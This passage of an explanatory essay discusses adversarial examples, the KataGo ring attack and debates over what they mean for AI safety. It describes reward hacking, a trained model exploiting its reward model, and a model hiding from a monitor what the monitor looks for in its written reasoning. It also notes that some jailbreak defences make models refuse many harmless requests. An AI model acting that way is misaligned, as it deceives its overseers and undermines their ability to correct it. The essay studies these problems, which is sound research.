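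Inputs have so many dimensions that even a million training examples leave a model's behaviour loosely constrained in most directions, and random testing almost never finds the resulting errors. This is the most promising explanation for both the errors caused by small changes and those that occur in strange situations, because it applies whether the attacker causes the error by slightly changing pixels or by placing Go stones. But nobody has shown that KataGo misjudges rings of stones for this reason.

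According to a newer theory, these failures result from how networks store information. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but the concepts then interfere with one another. If three concepts share two dimensions, for example, the best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart. Moving the network's internal state by 1 along one direction then changes its reading of each of the other two concepts by −0.5. An attacker could combine many such side effects.

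*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, it showed only that adversarial training changed superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds that networks trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

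In principle, this theory covers every kind of neural network, but it fits two of the older results badly. Softmax regression is vulnerable to adversarial attacks even though it has no hidden layer in which concepts could interfere. Attacks also didn't transfer between nine DeepSpeech networks, even though the networks learned from the same data. This may be because an attack had to get a whole sentence right.

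Some researchers have argued that making image classifiers more robust makes them less accurate. Such a trade-off can't be the common cause of these failures because, as Tseng and colleagues note, Go has no fundamental one. A perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. In practice KataGo did get somewhat weaker during the nine rounds of attack and defence, but that is a limit of the training method.

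### Is the general claim trivial?

Any imperfect system does worst on some input, and any imperfect Go player loses to some opponent. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a stronger theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with a great many inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varied inputs. If that is right, we learn almost nothing about machine learning from the fact that its systems have adversarial examples.

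Some of the evidence is this weak. If a trained opponent wins just over half its games, as the test in *Reinforcement Learning* required, that shows only that the agent doesn't play perfectly, which everyone already assumed. The general claim becomes interesting when the failures are easy to find and unlike any error a person would make. Experiments can measure both, and the results could have contradicted the claim.

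Many of the failures took little effort to produce, and the adversaries in the simulated robot experiments needed only a small fraction of the training their victims had received. The ring attack took a lot of effort to discover, but afterwards a skilled player could carry it out unaided. The failure is also very unlike a human one, since amateurs can easily learn to avoid it.

By the same standard, the newest chatbots are considerably less vulnerable. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded against some models ten or twenty times as often as against Claude Opus 5. A trivial claim would be equally true of every imperfect system, so it could not distinguish Claude Opus 5 from those models.

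### People are slightly susceptible too

Attacks on machines can also affect people slightly, although the comparison with human error assumes they don't. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two copies of one photograph, of an omelette for example. They had altered one copy to push image networks towards the label "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked participants, with no time limit, which copy looked more like a cat.

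When no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 256, participants chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Participants also answered differently when the team asked about the other category, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

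Measured from chance, the network's lean was about eighteen times as large as the human one. Inattentive participants probably widened the gap a little. More importantly, people almost always named an altered picture correctly when they saw it on its own, even after changes of 16 levels. The attack shifted people's forced guesses between two wrong answers, whereas it can make a network confidently replace the right answer with a wrong one.

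Earlier experiments used stranger pictures, many of them visibly artificial, and reached conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict fairly reliably how a machine will label such pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. The agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and of possible answers. The 2023 experiment avoids part of this problem because both copies show the same scene.

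Larger changes can sway people much more. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image networks to resist small changes, then computed larger changes that still fooled the networks. These larger changes also altered people's answers when they saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The altered pictures were at most 30 from the originals on the distance measure used, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart.

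So human vision has weak points that an optimiser can find, as Ford's argument would predict. People respond faintly to some of the same patterns as networks do, which supports the idea that networks pick up patterns really present in pictures. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers on the omelette experiment, worries that stronger adversarial images could manipulate people, though the experiment didn't test that. For the general claim, the size of the gap matters more than whether people have weak points.

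### A verdict on each narrow version

The modality version, that these failures come from image data, is wrong. Attacks have also succeeded through sound, text and joint positions, and the robot result alone would be enough to refute it. Images may still be the easiest inputs to attack, because an attacker can change many numbers very slightly.

Linear, recurrent and fully connected systems have failed, and so have transformers that read text or Go boards, so the usual architectural explanation, which blames convolution, is also wrong. Architecture probably still affects how vulnerable a system is. On the 24 supplied games, ResTNet's mixture of convolutional and transformer layers cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But those games came from an attacker trained against KataGo, and such figures can be misleading. The original attacker also rarely beat the pure transformer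 until Tseng's team retrained the attacker. Tseng and colleagues also report that most comparisons on images find transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks, though other researchers dispute this.

Piekniewski's broader complaint about feedforward networks is harder to dismiss, and the attacks on DeepSpeech did not settle it. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which adding loops within or between layers made image networks more robust. The improvement was partial, much less than he hoped for, but his claim remains open for fully recurrent networks.

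The evidence against the classifier version, under which agents that act or plan should be safe, is about as strong as the evidence against the modality version. The robots acted over many steps and still failed reliably. KataGo also looks ahead, and its search made the ring attack harder but didn't stop it.

Under the capability version, the flaw should vanish at or above human skill, and KataGo is a clear counterexample. One counterexample refutes a claim about all highly skilled systems, but the evidence for a wider pattern is thin. AlphaZero also lost to a trained opponent, though nobody knows exactly how strong that copy was. The transformer Go program doesn't settle the question, because *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. All three systems play Go and learned in much the same way.

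Christiano's more careful guess was that large networks would become robust with plenty of data and adversarial training. This is still unresolved, with the nine rounds of training on KataGo as evidence against it and the recent progress of chatbots as evidence for it.

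## What did researchers conclude about AI safety?

Much of the interest in the Go attacks came from people who wanted to know whether much more capable AI systems will have similar blind spots, and how dangerous that would be. The attacks are evidence about whether the flaw in Go programs reflects a general weakness of machine learning. Drawing a conclusion about AI safety from KataGo's losses also requires knowing whether such a weakness would lead to AI systems with the wrong goals, which the attacks don't test.

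### What people remember expecting

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR AI who worked on the robot and Go attacks, said in a 2023 online discussion that when he began the Go project, about half of the people who commented on it thought he was extremely unlikely to find an exploit. The other half thought exploits obviously existed, so demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident. Gleave ran no survey and later wished he had, so the even split is his recollection of the people who happened to talk to him.

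Gleave had thought KataGo was very likely to have an exploit, because other machine-learning systems had them. He was much less sure how easy it would be to find, since the attacker had to beat KataGo's search as well as its network. There was also evidence that more training data made image classifiers harder to fool. After the team patched KataGo against the first attack, they considered cancelling the next adversary's training but let it continue because some processors were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped. Gleave says the project led him to expect robustness to improve less with scale than he had thought.

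A commenter in the same discussion believed that many people in 2015 would have said the problem was limited to image classifiers, or at least that it wouldn't affect vastly superhuman Go programs. This is a guess made eight years later by someone who knew the results. It is consistent with the shortage of written statements of the narrow view from those years, but it can't substitute for such statements. An opposing recollection has slightly better support. One participant remembered expecting such exploits when AlphaZero appeared, and mentioned a small 2018 project that had found one in the much simpler game of connect-four.

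### Was the Go result a curiosity?

Another commenter called the Go result a curiosity, arguing that the ring attack exploited a weakness in one kind of network and that further training would almost certainly remove it.

One person replied to the sceptic that fixing one weakness is little evidence of how many remain, especially in Go, where few people have a reason to look for more. They doubted that the sceptic would bet at 1,000 to 1 against somebody finding a new weakness in 50 researcher-years of work, and asked the sceptic to name systems that would turn out to be free of such flaws. The sceptic then explained that the claim covered only the ring attack. Even that narrower claim looks weak, because a transformer also lost to rings and KataGo kept losing to new ones after more training.

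Another commenter thought it trivial that KataGo had adversarial examples, because the network was too small. Some theory relates the number of weights a network needs for robustness to the difficulty of its data. The commenter estimated that a robust Go network might need around 100 billion weights if Go is about as hard as classifying ImageNet photographs. KataGo has about 0.1 billion, a thousandth of that. The estimate is rough and rests on an unproven assumption, but if it is right, KataGo is poor evidence about very large models. In the later tests on language models, size alone improved robustness on only some tasks.

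People who accepted that the weakness was real disagreed about whether it made AI more dangerous. The commenter who had estimated KataGo's size thought it did, because the exploit was hard to find but easy to use. Anyone can practise against a released safe model for as long as they like. A rogue system that kept retraining itself would be a much harder target, because nobody would have a current copy to practise on.

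Someone else pointed out that people could use the weakness against a dangerous AI. For instance, an AI that had secretly broken into a server might have trouble hiding the break-in from testers who could try adversarial inputs on it. Another participant took the result as a sign that AI was less capable than it seemed and expected progress to stall in the coming years, a forecast that now looks wrong.

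### When one AI system supervises another

In March 2023, FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that neither great skill nor generality had been enough to make a system robust. Attackers had beaten both KataGo, which was superhuman in a narrow field, and language models, which were general but less capable. FAR AI accepted that a system that was both highly skilled and general might be robust. But its best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit every machine-learning system then in use for a non-trivial task.

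Results in image classification supported this pessimism, even after nearly a decade of research on defences. One of the best methods of 2022 could guarantee the right answer on 77.8% of ImageNet pictures when an attacker made very small changes, while the best ordinary classifier got 91.0% of unaltered pictures right. When the changes were three times as large, but still invisible to people, the method could guarantee the right answer on only 54.6%, which is less than the 62% that a network called AlexNet got right on unaltered pictures in 2012.

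FAR AI was less worried about outsiders attacking a powerful AI system than about the system exploiting the AI that supervises it. Many plans for alignment use a "helper" system to train or check a "main" one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the main model's answers, and the helper, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the main model to get high scores from the reward model. If some bad answers also get high scores, training will push the main model towards them, which researchers call reward hacking. An attacker's algorithm works the same way when it changes pixels to produce a wrong label.

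FAR AI judged the risk by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strongly its situation would favour doing so:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
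| Imitating people, then strengthening the imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Using AI tools to audit a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. Imitation is rated well because training rewards the system for matching the demonstrations, so there is no score to inflate, but it can't take a system far beyond human skill. Auditing is safer than training because the audit result doesn't directly adjust the system. However, a developer who has spent a lot of money on a system will probably respond to a failed audit by changing the training and trying again, and after enough rounds, the system that passes may be one whose faults the audit misses.

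FAR AI also estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These estimates imply an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will still be vulnerable. FAR AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could always trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade.

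A solution might still come late, because once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, companies and governments would spend far more on defending them, and AI could do part of the research. Cryptography is a precedent for late success. Codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades, and a US standard from 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, is still considered secure in practice. But attackers would have better AI too, and intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness, since people fall victim to cults. These considerations make each outcome plausible, but they don't determine the percentages, which FAR AI presented as its own judgment.

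Chatbots have since become much harder to attack, which is some reason to raise the 20%. But published results can be a poor guide to how well a defence works. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence from a top security conference whose inventors had noticed that following the gradient in the direction that should cause errors made their classifier more accurate. Carlini followed it in the opposite direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on ordinary pictures. It worries him that this happened with image classifiers, the kind of system researchers know best how to test.

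Gleave has continued to work on testing. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discusses FAR AI's comparison of leading developers' safeguards against misuse, which had mixed results. Those tests measure how well a model withstands its users, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward model can resist exploitation by the model it is training.

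### Does the weakness only cost more data?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with FAR AI about reward models in online exchanges with Gleave in 2023. He thought that a reward model's weakness mostly means that training needs more human ratings. If the main model starts producing bad answers that the reward model overrates, people rate samples of these answers low, and the developer retrains the reward model on the new ratings until it stops overrating them. The reward model never becomes robust to every input, but it only has to be accurate about the kinds of answers that the main model currently gives.

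Greenblatt added that larger models seemed to need less human data. He also said that reward hacking would show up early, in products that worked badly, so companies would have a commercial reason to fix it. One newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model for it to exploit. He accepted that his argument holds only if the people giving the ratings are not fooled themselves.

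Gleave largely agreed about the simple case. At worst, he thought, the main model would move from one trick to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. In practice, developers also limit how far training can change the model. They subtract a penalty from the reward model's score:

adjusted score = score − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example with β = 0.1, a reward model gives a sensible answer 6 points and a string of gibberish 9. If training has made the sensible answer ten times as likely as before, its adjusted score is about 5.8. Gibberish starts out so improbable that training might have to make it 10²⁰ times as likely for the model to produce it often, and its adjusted score would then be about 4.4.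 The sensible answer ends up with the higher score even though the reward model still overrates gibberish. However, the penalty also holds back useful changes, including those that would take the model well beyond what it learned from human text.

Gleave and Greenblatt disagreed about how much extra data is needed to make up for the weakness. Gleave thought the amount might grow exponentially, rather than proportionally, with the difficulty of the problem. For example, if the main model can freely combine 20 tricks, a reward model that understands each trick after one correction needs 20 corrections, while one that treats every combination as new needs about a million. KataGo's training against rings is a reason to take this possibility seriously. However, it was a harder test than Greenblatt's argument requires, because the attackers could search for any weakness, whereas a reward model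 only has to handle one main model's answers between corrections.

Gleave's better answer concerned work that people can't judge. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people evaluate such work, for instance by debating its merits in front of them. Greenblatt thought his argument about extra data would also apply there. But that argument depends on people noticing the bad answers, and if the main model's work fools both the helpers and the people, nobody will correct it. Gleave thought one possible solution was for a helper to answer "I don't know" when given an adversarial input, and for the oversight method to handle the missing answer. Recognising adversarial inputs is also an unsolved problem, though he thought it might be easier than resisting them.

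Developers have since added further checks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) discusses combining a fixed program that verifies answers with a learned reward model and a monitor that reads the main model's written reasoning. According to the essay, this should catch much of the obvious cheating. But training then maximises the combined output of these parts, so the main model can still exploit any error they leave uncorrected. For instance, its written reasoning might hide what the monitor is looking for. Although the essay describes the main model as "in some sense" an adversary of its supervisors, it also calls this the old problem of an imperfect reward.

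Greenblatt and Gleave agreed more about policy than about the size of the problem. Gleave thought that full robustness was probably out of reach, but that fairly basic methods might still be enough to make AI go well. He was most interested in training methods that don't need robust helper models, which FAR AI's essay had called fault-tolerant alignment. He suggested returning the main model to an earlier version whenever people found that it had exploited the reward model, so that the developer would never build on a model that had learned the exploit. He expected this to take much more data than ordinary training, and suggested that the difference in data would measure how serious the weakness is in practice.

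### Is training an AI like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 5%, made a broader objection in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a response to Yudkowsky rather than to FAR AI. Yudkowsky recommends that alignment researchers adopt a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that an intelligent opponent will find any flaw. Pope thought this was the wrong habit for training an AI to have good values, because that part of alignment involves no such opponent.

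If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon concentrate on the other 1%, and the measure will block almost nothing. According to Pope, a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is much less vulnerable, because the training algorithm won't change to defeat it. He agreed that the users of a finished chatbot can be adversaries who search for harmful inputs, but said that the chatbot doesn't try to jailbreak itself.

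Pope also denied that good values require perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any person act badly, he argued, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thought the test should be whether a person or an AI avoids situations that would corrupt its values, and that chatbots already showed a weak preference for doing so. In an imagined hospital scenario, GPT-4 chose to turn off its cameras to avoid adversarial inputs about half the time, not counting replies in which it said it couldn't control them. This is thin evidence, because Pope had adjusted the scenario to get usable answers, and describing a precaution is much easier than recognising an attack. KataGo, for example, usually noticed the ring trap only when it was too late to escape.

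FAR AI's essay gives a reason to doubt that training is free of adversaries. The main system learns to raise the helper's score, so FAR AI describes their relationship as "inherently adversarial" even if the main system is unsophisticated. The fast gradient sign method, which has no plans or intelligence, still finds errors in networks far more complex than itself. Training also involves a great many attempts, and repeated attempts make it easier to find the helper's errors, just as they make it easier to attack chatbots.

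Pope advised avoiding bad behaviour by not rewarding it, but acknowledged that this is hard when the reward comes from a learned model whose exact workings nobody knows. A simple search is enough to exploit reward models, so the comparison with security still holds for them even if he is right about intelligent opponents.

In the comments, Matthew Gray objected that AI research aims to build something intelligent, so the product itself may be the opponent. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. Gray agreed that the training algorithm isn't adversarial. They disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned system. Gray thought that most choices of training data and objective would produce one, so developers have to look for flaws beforehand. Pope thought that human data and large pretrained models made good outcomes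 much easier to reach. Adversarial examples can't settle this, because they show how a finished system responds to an attack, not what goals it learned in training.

### From a weakness to the wrong goals

KataGo was rewarded in training for winning, and nothing in its defeats suggests that it was pursuing anything else. It lost because it misjudged the board. Robustness to attack is separate from having the right goal, and a perfectly robust system could still pursue a harmful one. The attacks on robots, speech recognisers and classifiers are likewise evidence about errors rather than goals, however many are found.

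The word "misalignment" makes the two problems easier to confuse. Salvatore and colleagues use it in their paper's title to mean a mismatch between what a network and a person would accept as, say, a picture of a cat. In debates about AI risk, it usually means that a system is working towards something its developers don't want.

FAR AI's argument about helpers could connect errors to goals, but it needs several further premises. The supervising system must have errors that training can find, and training must find them before people notice. The main system must then learn something more lasting than a trick that works on one reward model, and what it learns must be harmful outside training. The attacks support the first premise and, to some extent, the second. They don't show what a system learns from being rewarded for a trick.

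Gleave's main worry was that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might train some part of the system to work against its developers. When they later discovered and penalised the behaviour, training might remove that part or only make it better at escaping notice; he was unsure which. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect lasting harm from training a system on a changing series of tricks, and thought the usual result would be a somewhat less useful product.

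Chatbots are a harder case than KataGo, because an attack on a chatbot often targets the training meant to align it. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that attackers exploit conflicts between the norms a model has learned, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. According to the paper, current defences treat the symptoms, and some make models refuse many harmless requests. It proposes making models much better at noticing such conflicts and reasoning about them. If this diagnosis is right, a successful jailbreak shows that a chatbot's values are too shallow to settle the conflict, which is different from having a harmful goal. The paper notes that people can fall for the same kind of attack even though they can reason about their norms, but it argues that AI systems should be more resistant than people because they may be able to do more harm.
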